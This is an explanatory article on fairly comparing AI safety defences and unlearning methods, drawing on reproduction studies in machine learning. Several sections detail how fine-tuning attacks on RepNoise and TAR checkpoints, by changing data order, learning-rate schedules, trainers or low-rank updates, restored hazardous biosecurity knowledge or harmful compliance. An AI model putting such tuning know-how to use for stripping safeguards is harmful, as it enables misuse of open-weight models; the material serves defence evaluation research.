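# Fair comparison of AI safety defences and unlearning methods: published hyperparameters, reproduction and tuning

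## What is being compared when two defences are compared?

In this literature, a defence is a training procedure meant to make a large language model refuse harmful requests, lack hazardous knowledge, or keep either property after someone changes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It serves as a defence when it removes hazardous knowledge such as virology know-how, but it can also be used for privacy, for example to remove a private person's biography.

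Researchers who propose a defence or unlearning method normally publish a table in which it outscores several older methods, called baselines. They usually have to rerun the baselines themselves, because the original papers used different models, data or tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) listed the tests used to evaluate four published defences and found that no test was common to all four. The scores in such a table therefore depend on how one team ran the methods, as well as on the methods themselves.

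### What the methods do to a model

Gradient difference is a simple place to start, since its two halves return in most of the other methods. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used it as one of four baselines. It needs a forget set F, the data whose knowledge should go, and a retain set R, the data on which performance should stay. For a question with an answer of n tokens (word pieces) a₁ … aₙ, the model's loss is the average negative log-probability of the right tokens:

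ℓ = −(1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Write L(F) and L(R) for the average of ℓ over each set. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient difference lowers

D = −L(F) + L(R)

which means raising the loss on the forget set and holding it down on the retain set. In its plainest form, each training step changes the weights w to w + η∇L(F) − η∇L(R), where ∇ is the direction in which a loss grows fastest and η, the learning rate, is the size of the step. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for such experiments, put a weight on each half: −γL(F) + αL(R).

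Those weights can change which model scores better. Suppose every answer is one token long, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01 on the forget set and 0.9 on the retain set. The losses are 4.61 and 0.11, so D is −4.50. A wrecked model with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 has losses of 9.21 and 4.61, so its D is −4.61, which counts as better because it is lower. Doubling the retain weight α changes the two values to −4.39 and 0.00, and the usable model scores better again. The wrecked model can win because the forget loss has no upper limit. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran the forget half alone (gradient ascent), the model's usefulness soon fell to zero, and forgetting improved briefly before it got worse too. How good gradient ascent looks therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

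Other unlearning methods change one or both halves. KL minimisation keeps the forget half but replaces the retain loss with the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions on the retain set. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of each forget-set answer relative to the starting model, and this effect weakens once the answer has become unlikely. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) moves the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on retain text near their original values.

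Defences against tampering must also survive further training, because anyone who holds the weights can continue to train them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin, removable wrapper around a capability that stays in the model. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes RepNoise, which trains the model to preserve its performance on harmless text, raise its loss on harmful text and push its internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to ordinary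 safety training, based on how much one simulated harmful training step would reduce the loss on harmful data.

### The measures

Five measures come up again and again in comparisons of these methods.

- TOFU asks a model to forget some of 200 fictitious authors and yields two numbers, both better when higher: forget quality, the p-value of a test comparing the model with one that never saw those authors, and model utility, which combines nine scores on what it should still know.
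- MUSE concerns news articles and books, and a good result, on Dorna and colleagues' account of its tests, is little verbatim reproduction, few right answers about the removed text, no telltale sign that the text was ever in the training data, and intact performance elsewhere.
- WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and lower accuracy is better, down to the chance level of 25 per cent.
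- StrongREJECT grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness, so lower is safer.
- MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and higher is better.

A comparison of defences needs to measure the model's usefulness as well as its safety. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a safeguard very hard to remove but would also make the model useless.

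### What goes into one score

A score in a results table depends on at least five things:

score = f(objective, configuration, code, seed, evaluation)

The objective is the formula, such as D above, and is what people usually mean by "the method". A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the number of steps or the weight of a loss term. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values. The objective and the configuration are not entirely separate. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient approaches that of gradient ascent as its hyperparameter β goes to zero, so a researcher who reruns NPO with a tiny β is in effect testing gradient ascent.

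Code matters because a defence's published formula can differ from what its code computes. Rosati and colleagues derive RepNoise's noise term with the KL divergence but compute it layer by layer with a different distance. To save compute, Huang and colleagues treat a second-derivative term in Booster's gradient as constant. Anyone who rebuilt either defence from its main equation alone would be running a slightly different method. Dorna and colleagues note that the code bases for two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, use different formulations of NPO.

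The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as data order. In TOFU's version of gradient difference, it also determines which retain examples the model sees, since the program draws one at random for each forget example. Maini and colleagues rejected raw probability as a measure of forgetting partly because two models that never saw the forget set can assign it different probabilities when only their seeds differ.

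RepNoise's own results show how much the choice of evaluation can matter. Rosati and colleagues compared RepNoise with Security Vectors, a defence for cases where the defender still controls the fine-tuning. After the mildest attack, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 0.08 and Security Vectors 0.07. After the strongest, which used a higher learning rate and more data, RepNoise scored 0.12 and Security Vectors 0.66. A paper that reported only the mildest attack would have shown a tie. The choice of summary score can also matter. Dorna and colleagues ranked the methods differently on TOFU when they left privacy out of the total.

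The training protocol consists of the configuration, data, data order, code, stopping rule and starting model. An implementation artifact is a difference in results that comes from the protocol or the evaluation code rather than from the idea of the method.

To choose a configuration, researchers can take the published settings, meaning those in the method's original paper or official code. They can also impose one shared configuration on every method, as Maini and colleagues did when they ran all four TOFU baselines for five epochs (passes through the forget set) at one learning rate. Or they can run a per-method search, tuning each method's hyperparameters separately, which Dorna and colleagues chose because tuning can improve even simple baselines considerably. The search space is the set of configurations a search may try, and a grid is a search space listed value by value. Dorna and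 colleagues' grid for gradient difference combines five learning rates with four retain weights, giving twenty configurations. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the compute used to try them, and the selection rule is the score and constraints the researcher uses to pick one.

In a reproduction check, a researcher reruns a method in its original setting to see whether it gives the published result, before using it as a baseline. A released checkpoint is the set of trained weights that a method's authors published, which others can test without training anything.

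### Three readings of a results table

Suppose a table shows method X ahead of method Y. A reader could take it to mean any of these:

- the idea behind X is better than the idea behind Y;
- X with this configuration is better than Y with that one;
- this trained checkpoint is better than that one.

The claim about checkpoints needs the least support, since only the evaluation has to be fair. Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended versions of one Llama model, including TAR's, using weights that the defences' authors had released. This is the right test for someone who wants to use one of those models, but it doesn't show how TAR would do on another model or with other hyperparameters. Their toolkit also contains re-implementations of seven defences, including TAR. A score from the re-implemented TAR depends on the configuration and code as well as on the method.

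Most authors want to make a claim about ideas, and a table supports that claim only if they have controlled everything else by holding it equal, choosing it for both methods through the same process, or varying it and showing that the ranking doesn't change. Maini and colleagues make this kind of claim when they report that methods with access to the retain set beat methods without it, and they offer gradient difference against gradient ascent as the like-for-like case. This comparison is fairly clean because the two objectives differ by one term, the configuration is the same, and the plots show each run epoch by epoch, which partly addresses the choice of stopping point. However, it uses a single learning rate, which may not suit both objectives equally well.

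An invented example shows why a single shared value can mislead. The scores below are made up, and higher is better.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Method Y | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| X minus Y | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

X wins by 0.15 under setting 1, and Y wins by 0.15 under setting 2. If each method gets its better setting, X wins by 0.05, and if the scores are averaged over the two settings, both methods get 0.60. All four results correctly describe the same runs. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction between method and setting, because the effect of switching from Y to X depends on the setting. Without an interaction, the margin would be the same under every setting, so any shared setting would be enough to compare the methods.

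The flattering column can end up in print without anyone cheating. X may simply have been developed in Setting 1, and real comparisons have reversed in much this way. Also, if scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a lead of 0.05 could easily be luck.

In much of machine learning, a mistaken ranking of methods loses some accuracy and wastes some effort. With safeguards, the harm can be greater and harder to undo, especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hossain and colleagues observe that after release the developer cannot enforce protections during or after other people's fine-tuning, so any protection must already be in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues add that, under American tort law, a developer whose model can easily be made to cause critical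 harm may have failed to take reasonable care.

Papers have overestimated these defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial training, while tests by outside teams put the best defences at several hundred. Huang and colleagues mention later studies in which TAR and RepNoise failed under some attacks. The opposite error, in which a sound defence looks useless because someone ran it badly as a baseline, is harder to notice because people stop working on the defence. A developer who chose X because of its results in setting 1, but whose own training resembled setting 2, would release a model that scores 0.50 when Y would have given 0.65, and could not recall the copies.

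## Has unequal tuning misled machine-learning researchers before?

Unequal tuning has misled machine-learning researchers several times. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in at least six branches of machine learning reran published comparisons under more even conditions, and many of the reported gains shrank. Some newer methods lost their lead, and some kept a smaller one. In other cases, the rerun showed only that the original experiments were inconclusive, which is a weaker finding than showing that the new method doesn't work.

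### Language models and image generators

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The standard design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997, and by 2017 papers had reported better results from newer designs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the newer designs themselves explained the improvement. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model's prediction leaves for the next word, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, earlier papers had reported 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million weights, 65.4 for a recurrent highway network (RHN) with 24 million, and 64.0 for NAS, a design found by automated search, with 25 million.

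Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights and the same automatic tuner, which adjusted six or seven hyperparameters for each. At 24 million weights, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the RHN 62.2. The RHN had improved on its published score by about 3 points and the LSTM by more than 10. They think the RHN most likely improved less because its designers had already tuned it heavily during development, which is hard to avoid when building something new. They also retrained their best models with fresh seeds and judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable, so the LSTM's lead is probably not luck. Another team working in parallel got an LSTM of the same size down to 57.3.

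The LSTM's lead was larger on a second corpus, Wikitext-2. On a third, where models predict single characters, the larger LSTM and RHN tied. But Melis and colleagues had trained both for about a tenth as long as the RHN's designers had, and neither matched the best published RHN. So the newer designs no longer had an advantage on the first two corpora, and the result on the third is inconclusive. Melis and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that their setup happened to favour LSTMs.

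The evidence on image generators is more mixed than its reputation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other: a generator makes images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, most of them differing in the loss function. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven. They used one network architecture for nearly all of them, drew 100 random configurations per variant on each of four image sets, picked the best and retrained it 50 times with different seeds. Their score was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Three of the seven variants are enough to show the pattern:

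| Mean FID after tuning | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (an original version) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of any variant consistently beating the non-saturating GAN. Compared with that GAN, WGAN GP was far better on the CelebA face images but far worse on the MNIST digits. WGAN had a lower (better) mean score on all four datasets, by a very small margin on MNIST and by almost 14 points on CelebA, where the standard deviation between seeds was only 2 to 3 points. The study showed that the best score from an unstated amount of searching is poor evidence of a general ranking, since a weaker variant with a large tuning budget can beat a stronger one with a small budget. It did not show that the variants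 are equal.

Lucic and colleagues also warned that bigger networks and harder images might bring out larger differences. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark, reports differences between architectures. For example, it found that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more diverse but lower-quality images than BigGAN. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Lucic and colleagues deliberately held the architecture almost constant.

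### Metric learning and the copied baseline

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together, which is useful for image search and face verification. Many papers had reported large improvements over two classic methods: more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, and nearly 50 per cent over the triplet loss.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) looked into where the low baseline scores came from. Some seem to come from a single 2016 paper, whose version of the two old losses used only a small fraction of the image pairs and triplets available in each batch. That paper also set the margin, the triplet loss's main hyperparameter, to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. Later authors mostly copied the scores instead of running the baselines themselves.

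The comparisons were unequal in other ways too. One widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet50 network while its competitors used GoogleNet. Even before any metric learning, ResNet50's top result on a set of car photographs is a match 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.9 per cent for GoogleNet. The official code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on one dataset. In most papers, researchers also used the test set to pick their best result.

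Musgrave and colleagues reran 13 losses with the same network and batch size. They gave each loss 50 rounds of automatic search, chose configurations without looking at the test classes, and averaged ten final runs. On bird photographs, the 2006 contrastive loss came first, with 68.1 per cent of first matches correct. It scored 81.8 per cent on cars, against 85.5 for the best newer loss, and 73.1 per cent on product photographs, against 76.2. The confidence intervals are all under half a point, so the newer losses' leads of 3 to 4 points on cars and products look real, but they are far smaller than the doubling that the papers had claimed. Musgrave and colleagues conclude that newer losses do marginally better than the classics and sometimes only match them.

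Their experiment was meant to be a fair comparison, but it also had a weakness, which they reported. A loss called FastAP came last on the bird photographs at the shared batch size of 32. When they repeated the test at 256, the other losses scored about the same as before, but FastAP improved a lot and matched them. A reader who saw only the main table would have dismissed FastAP because of a shared setting that didn't suit it.

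### Optimisers and the hyperparameter nobody tuned

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Plain gradient descent steps along the current gradient, while Momentum steps along a running combination m of recent gradients. Adam also rescales the step for each weight. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, its update is

w ← w − α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that Adam's designers added to prevent division by zero. Most people leave ε at 0.00000001. But if ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly constant and the update becomes roughly w ← w − (α/ε) · m, which is Momentum with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam therefore contains Momentum as a limiting case, and Momentum in turn contains plain gradient descent. A fully tuned Adam should never lose to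 a fully tuned Momentum on whatever score the tuning optimises.

Yet published experiments had shown Adam losing. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) revisited two such studies, first checking that they could reproduce the results. The first study, from 2017, had tuned only the learning rate and its decay. Using that study's code and grid, Choi and colleagues reproduced Adam's higher test error on an image task. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers had nearly identical error. The second study, from 2019, had tuned only the learning rate. The wider search moved Adam from behind Momentum to ahead of it on an image task, and from slightly behind plain gradient descent to ahead of it on a language task.

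This is unusually good evidence because only the tuning changed between the original ranking and the new one. The earlier studies had tested Adam with ε at its default, so they had not established that Adam itself was worse. The default was often a bad choice, since the best values of ε across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude.

The choice of optimiser can still matter. On one language-modelling task, Adam reached the target error in 60 per cent as many steps as Momentum, even after full tuning. Choi and colleagues limit their claims to searches of tens to hundreds of trials on similar tasks, and they did not vary the batch size.

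They argue that giving every optimiser the same search space is not automatically fair, because hyperparameters that share a name can need different values in different optimisers. Their argument about limiting cases also applies to NPO, since gradient ascent is a limiting case of it. If gradient ascent beats a tuned NPO under the same stopping rule, one of the first things to check is whether the search included small values of β.

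### Defences against adversarial examples

The closest precedent for safety defences comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. The standard defence, adversarial training, alternates between two steps. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, and then the classifier trains on the changed image. Robust error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong under attack.

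By 2019 researchers had proposed several improvements to adversarial training. The best known was TRADES, which balances robust error against ordinary error. Its designers reported 43.4 per cent robust error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and many people considered this a substantial advance over plain adversarial training.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that much of the apparent progress in adversarial training depended on when training stopped. Test error rises late in adversarial training, whereas in most deep learning it keeps falling or levels off, so most practitioners train for as long as they can. In a replication of the original PGD experiment, robust test error dropped to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4 per cent by the end, while the model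 was still improving on its training data. The same pattern appeared on four datasets, and on ImageNet the gap between the best and the final model was more than 20 points.

TRADES got worse with long training too, but its reported figure came from an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues' numbers for both methods make the effect easy to see:

| Robust error on CIFAR-10, per cent | Best checkpoint | End of training |
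|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES, as rerun by Rice and colleagues | 44.1 | 50.6 |

Plain adversarial training is ahead of TRADES by 0.9 points if both methods stop when they perform best, while TRADES is ahead by 0.8 if both run to the end. But comparing TRADES's published 43.4 with plain training run to the end makes TRADES seem 8 points better, and nearly all of that lead comes from the stopping rule. Rice and colleagues say early stopping could match the gains from virtually all the recent improvements on plain adversarial training.

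The new method therefore had no demonstrated advantage in robust error on this benchmark. But the figures don't measure ordinary error, which TRADES is also designed to control, and they hold for only one kind of attack. Rice and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints on the test set, which makes the errors in both rows of that column look lower than they should.

Researchers changed their practice as a result, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes early stopping as a default in adversarial training. The paper also reports that early stopping hardly matters when 20 million generated images are added to the ordinary CIFAR-10 training data. The best checkpoint then came at the end of training, whereas with the ordinary data alone it came before epoch 90 of 400. The value of early stopping can therefore depend on the training protocol.

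Besides the stopping point, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) examined other settings that differ between papers and often go unreported, such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Readers can't correct for a difference in weight decay if a paper doesn't report it.

Safety defences and unlearning methods can have the same problem, because the balance between their two goals can also shift during training, as it does with gradient ascent.

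### Code and seeds in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), with the same hyperparameters. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the average rewards over five random seeds were 1939, 834 and 205. A researcher who needed a TRPO baseline could have picked any of the three in good faith.

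Network size affected the algorithms just as unevenly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) scored 2790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one, while TRPO from the same code library scored 2828 and 2909. The two algorithms look about equal with the small network, but PPO looks far worse with the larger one. Henderson and colleagues also trained TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed so much that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, as if they had come from different algorithms. These results show that many published comparisons were too fragile to establish that an algorithm had an advantage, even if it did have one.

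*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO outperformed TRPO. Both algorithms are meant to keep each update small. TRPO explicitly limits how far the agent's behaviour may shift, while PPO clips the objective so that large shifts don't improve it further. Researchers generally credited the clipping for PPO's advantage. But the standard PPO code also contained nine additions that the usual TRPO baselines lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The PPO paper barely described these additions or left them out.

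Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran both algorithms with and without additions of this kind, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| TRPO with additions | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO without additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO without additions | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO beats TRPO by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the additions, PPO's lead halves on Walker2d and nearly vanishes on Hopper, and PPO trails by 224 on Humanoid. The Humanoid reversal calls for some caution, because Engstrom and colleagues searched over the additions when they tuned TRPO but kept the standard set for PPO, so this time TRPO had the wider search.

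The finding is still cited, and at least one survey overstates it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that implementation dominates algorithmic innovation, citing a later study of 250,000 trained agents and a catalogue of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games. It also says that PPO performs indistinguishably without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues' figures support this on Humanoid, where the unclipped version earned 831 against standard PPO's 806. On Walker2d, however, it earned 2867 against 3292, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues also used a search to choose the unclipped version's additions but not standard PPO's, so the comparison may understate what clipping contributes.

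## What can differ between a published method and someone else's run of it?

When researchers rerun a published method, they have to copy about a dozen choices, and papers rarely record all of them. Engstrom and colleagues' work on PPO showed that a few unrecorded additions to the code can greatly affect results in reinforcement learning. For safety defences, the most detailed evidence comes from Qi, Wei and colleagues' *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They repeated the tests that the designers of RepNoise and TAR had run on their own defences, then changed a few details at a time.

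Qi and colleagues attacked the checkpoints that the designers had released, so differences in the results had to come from the attack or the evaluation, not from how the defence was trained. But a fine-tuning attack is ordinary training on chosen data, so almost anything that can alter an attack can also alter a run that trains a defence or an unlearning method. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the designers said their defences would resist, and they consulted both teams to confirm that they had re-implemented the methods correctly. They studied only two defences, on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so their experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

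### The starting checkpoint

The name of a method may not identify a single model. Tamirisa and colleagues released a TAR checkpoint for biosecurity and later replaced it. They explain in the final version of their paper that the first checkpoint's retain data contained a lot of forget-set material, so the training partly preserved the knowledge it was meant to remove. They cleaned the data and retrained with the same method and hyperparameters, and the two checkpoints behave very differently in some tests.

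The base model can also differ. Tamirisa and colleagues compared several defences by how often the defended models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning attacks. TAR's rate was 63.9 per cent, and RepNoise's was 74.5. But they had applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the RepNoise checkpoint came from the older Llama-2-7B. Their table has no undefended Llama-2 model, so a reader can't tell how much of the 10.6-point gap comes from the base model rather than the defence. Comparing TAR with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which complied 72.5 per cent of the time, avoids this problem and gives a smaller gap of 8.6 points.

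### The data and their order

Two researchers can use the same dataset and still train on different examples if they filter or split it differently. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3 per cent of the test questions in the RepNoise code also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. When they ran their own version of the attack with new attack and test sets that didn't overlap, RepNoise still did no better than the undefended model. The overlap was a flaw in the original test, but it doesn't explain why their results differed from the published ones.

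The order of the training examples matters because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0, and two training examples. Example A has the loss ½(w − 1)², example B has the loss ½(w + 1)², and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on A and then B moves w to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while training on B and then A moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The final weights have opposite signs even though the data and hyperparameters are the same. In a large model the effect of order is often small, but it can be large when training is unstable.

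Rosati and colleagues' code for testing RepNoise did not shuffle the examples, so every attack presented them in the same order. The code also generated test answers by taking the most probable token at each step, so nothing in the test was random. Qi and colleagues ran this code on the official checkpoint with the original hyperparameters, data and harmfulness classifier, and reproduced the published results.

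Qi and colleagues then switched shuffling on and changed nothing else. They ran the attack with five seeds for each combination of three learning rates and two dataset sizes (1,000 and 10,000 examples). The published scores lay within the range that the five seeds produced. But at learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the most harmful of the five defended models was almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat with no defence. They don't make this claim for the lowest rate, 0.00003.

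They found the same pattern with TAR. They ran three attack configurations from the original paper on the second checkpoint, with five seeds each, and measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of WMDP. The checkpoint started near chance, which is 25 per cent. According to the original paper, two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 per cent. All three published values were plausible given the new runs. But with every configuration, at least one seed passed 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 71 per cent the model scored before TAR.

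### Exact reproduction and representative results

The RepNoise result was exactly reproducible but unrepresentative. Rosati and colleagues measured the harmfulness score after an attack with one fixed data order, and anyone who runs their code will get the same score. But people care about whether the defence survives fine-tuning, which depends on the scores across all the data orders an attacker might use. Repeating the run with the same order gives no information about the others.

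Suppose an attack breaks a defence under 40 per cent of possible data orders. A team that tests one fixed order has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the defence hold, and if it does, everyone who reruns the team's code will see it hold too. An attacker who tries five random orders will break it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. Qi and colleagues look at the worst of their five runs because the defender can't control the attacker's seed. For a researcher who only wants to know which of two training methods usually works better, the average over seeds would be more informative.

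RepNoise would have passed a reproduction check, since its code, checkpoint and published numbers all agreed. Passing shows that the researcher has set up the original experiment correctly, but not that the experiment gave a typical result. A mismatch doesn't prove that the original authors made a mistake either, because two teams that each report one run from a wide distribution can get very different numbers without either having a bug.

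Tamirisa and colleagues had intended to shuffle TAR's data, and their code was set to do so. But to divide the data among several processors, they used a component from Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used open-source AI libraries. When they looked into Qi and colleagues' results, they found that this component replaced the user's random seed with a default one. The bug was worse for TAR than it would have been for most methods, because TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and the tests used only data orders that the defence had already encountered in training.

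After fixing the problem, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's robustness varies with data order in attacks of 1,000 steps, but reported that it stays consistent for the first 500. This is compatible with the results of Qi and colleagues, who ran their attacks for 1,000 steps. The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The final version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, uses 500-step attacks by default and averages each attack over three seeds.

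### Which tokens count towards the loss

A training example for a chat model contains a prompt and an answer. If several examples of different lengths go into one batch, the software also fills the shorter ones with padding, meaningless tokens that make them all equally long. A loss mask specifies which tokens count:

ℓ = −(1/M) Σ mᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here mᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest, and M is the number of tokens that count. In the formula in the first section, only the answer tokens counted.

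Qi and colleagues found that the RepNoise attack code computed the loss on every token, including padding. If an example has 20 prompt tokens, 50 answer tokens and 130 padding tokens, the answer makes up a quarter of the average loss, and at first the model mostly learns to predict padding. This changes the direction in which the weights move, but it isn't equivalent to dividing the learning rate by four, because Adam rescales its steps. An attack trained partly on padding may be weaker than its hyperparameters suggest, which makes the defence look stronger. The same mistake in a baseline unlearning method would make the baseline look worse.

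### The trainer and its defaults

A trainer is the program that runs the training loop, which loads batches, computes gradients and updates the weights. Trainers have dozens of settings, such as whether to cap unusually large gradients, how much weight decay to apply, and what to do with an incomplete final batch. Most users leave nearly all of these at their defaults, so two researchers can copy every hyperparameter listed in a paper and still run different training procedures if their trainers have different defaults.

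The RepNoise and TAR teams each wrote their own trainer. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's standard trainer for supervised fine-tuning, using the same nominal hyperparameters. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more successful and more consistent, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. Against TAR, the attacks generally became more stable too.

Qi and colleagues changed more than the trainer in their RepNoise comparison, although their main text describes it as the only difference. Their appendix shows that they also corrected the loss mask and sampled the model's answers at random during testing, where the original code always took the most probable token. Any of the three changes could have contributed to the result. The TAR comparison is stronger evidence about trainers because they kept the original loss mask, but they didn't find out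 which part of the trainer made the difference.

### Schedule, batch size and type of update

Tamirisa and colleagues' final results show how much some individual settings matter. The figures below are WMDP-Bio accuracies for TAR after 500 steps of training on biology text, averaged over three seeds. The first row is the reference attack, and each later row changes one of its settings. The undefended model scores 71 per cent.

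| Change to the reference attack | WMDP-Bio accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Half the batch size | 25 |
| Double the batch size | 26 |
| Short warm-up of the learning rate | 25 |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts | 53 |
| Different optimiser | 43 |
| Low-rank updates | 68 |

The learning-rate schedule sets how the step size changes during training. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero, and some lower it again afterwards. The short warm-up in the table made no difference, but Qi and colleagues found a large effect when they lengthened the warm-up of one of the original 1,000-step attacks and let the rate decay afterwards. The original attack's results had varied widely between seeds, and it had sometimes failed. The modified attack recovered most of the accuracy every time, with practically the same amount of computation.

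Qi and colleagues found that under the original schedule, the gradients became enormous in the first few steps and the loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. If so, a low WMDP score after the attack may mean that the attacker broke the model, not that the knowledge had gone. This fits Tamirisa and colleagues' observation that when TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous topics low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary topics is low as well. They consider this acceptable because an attacker who wants a working model has to solve that problem. That is reasonable, but it means that the protection depends partly on a setting the attacker controls.

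Batch size is easy to copy incorrectly, because the number in a paper may refer to one processor or to the whole system. The quantity that matters is the effective batch size, the number of examples behind each update:

effective batch size = examples per processor × processors × accumulation steps

Gradient accumulation means adding the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. With 8 examples per processor, 4 processors and 2 accumulation steps, the effective batch size is 64. Someone who reads "64" as the number per processor and keeps the rest of the setup would train with an effective batch size of 512. When the number of steps is fixed, batch size also changes how much data the model sees. In Qi and colleagues' runs on the 6,046 forget examples, 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64 are almost 11 passes through the data, compared with about 5 at a batch size of 32.

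Chance variation between runs can also look like an effect of batch size. Two of the three original TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated differed only in batch size. In the original paper, the one with the smaller batch failed completely, while the one with the larger batch reached about 45 per cent. The gap was most likely due to chance variation in data order. Both attacks passed 60 per cent on at least one of the five new seeds, and in the table above, halving or doubling the batch has almost no effect, although those shorter runs can't settle what happens at 1,000 steps.

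The biggest change in the table comes from the type of update. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry of a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W fixed and learns a correction, so that the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Because the weights can then move only in certain directions, the same learning rate and number of steps produce a different kind of change.

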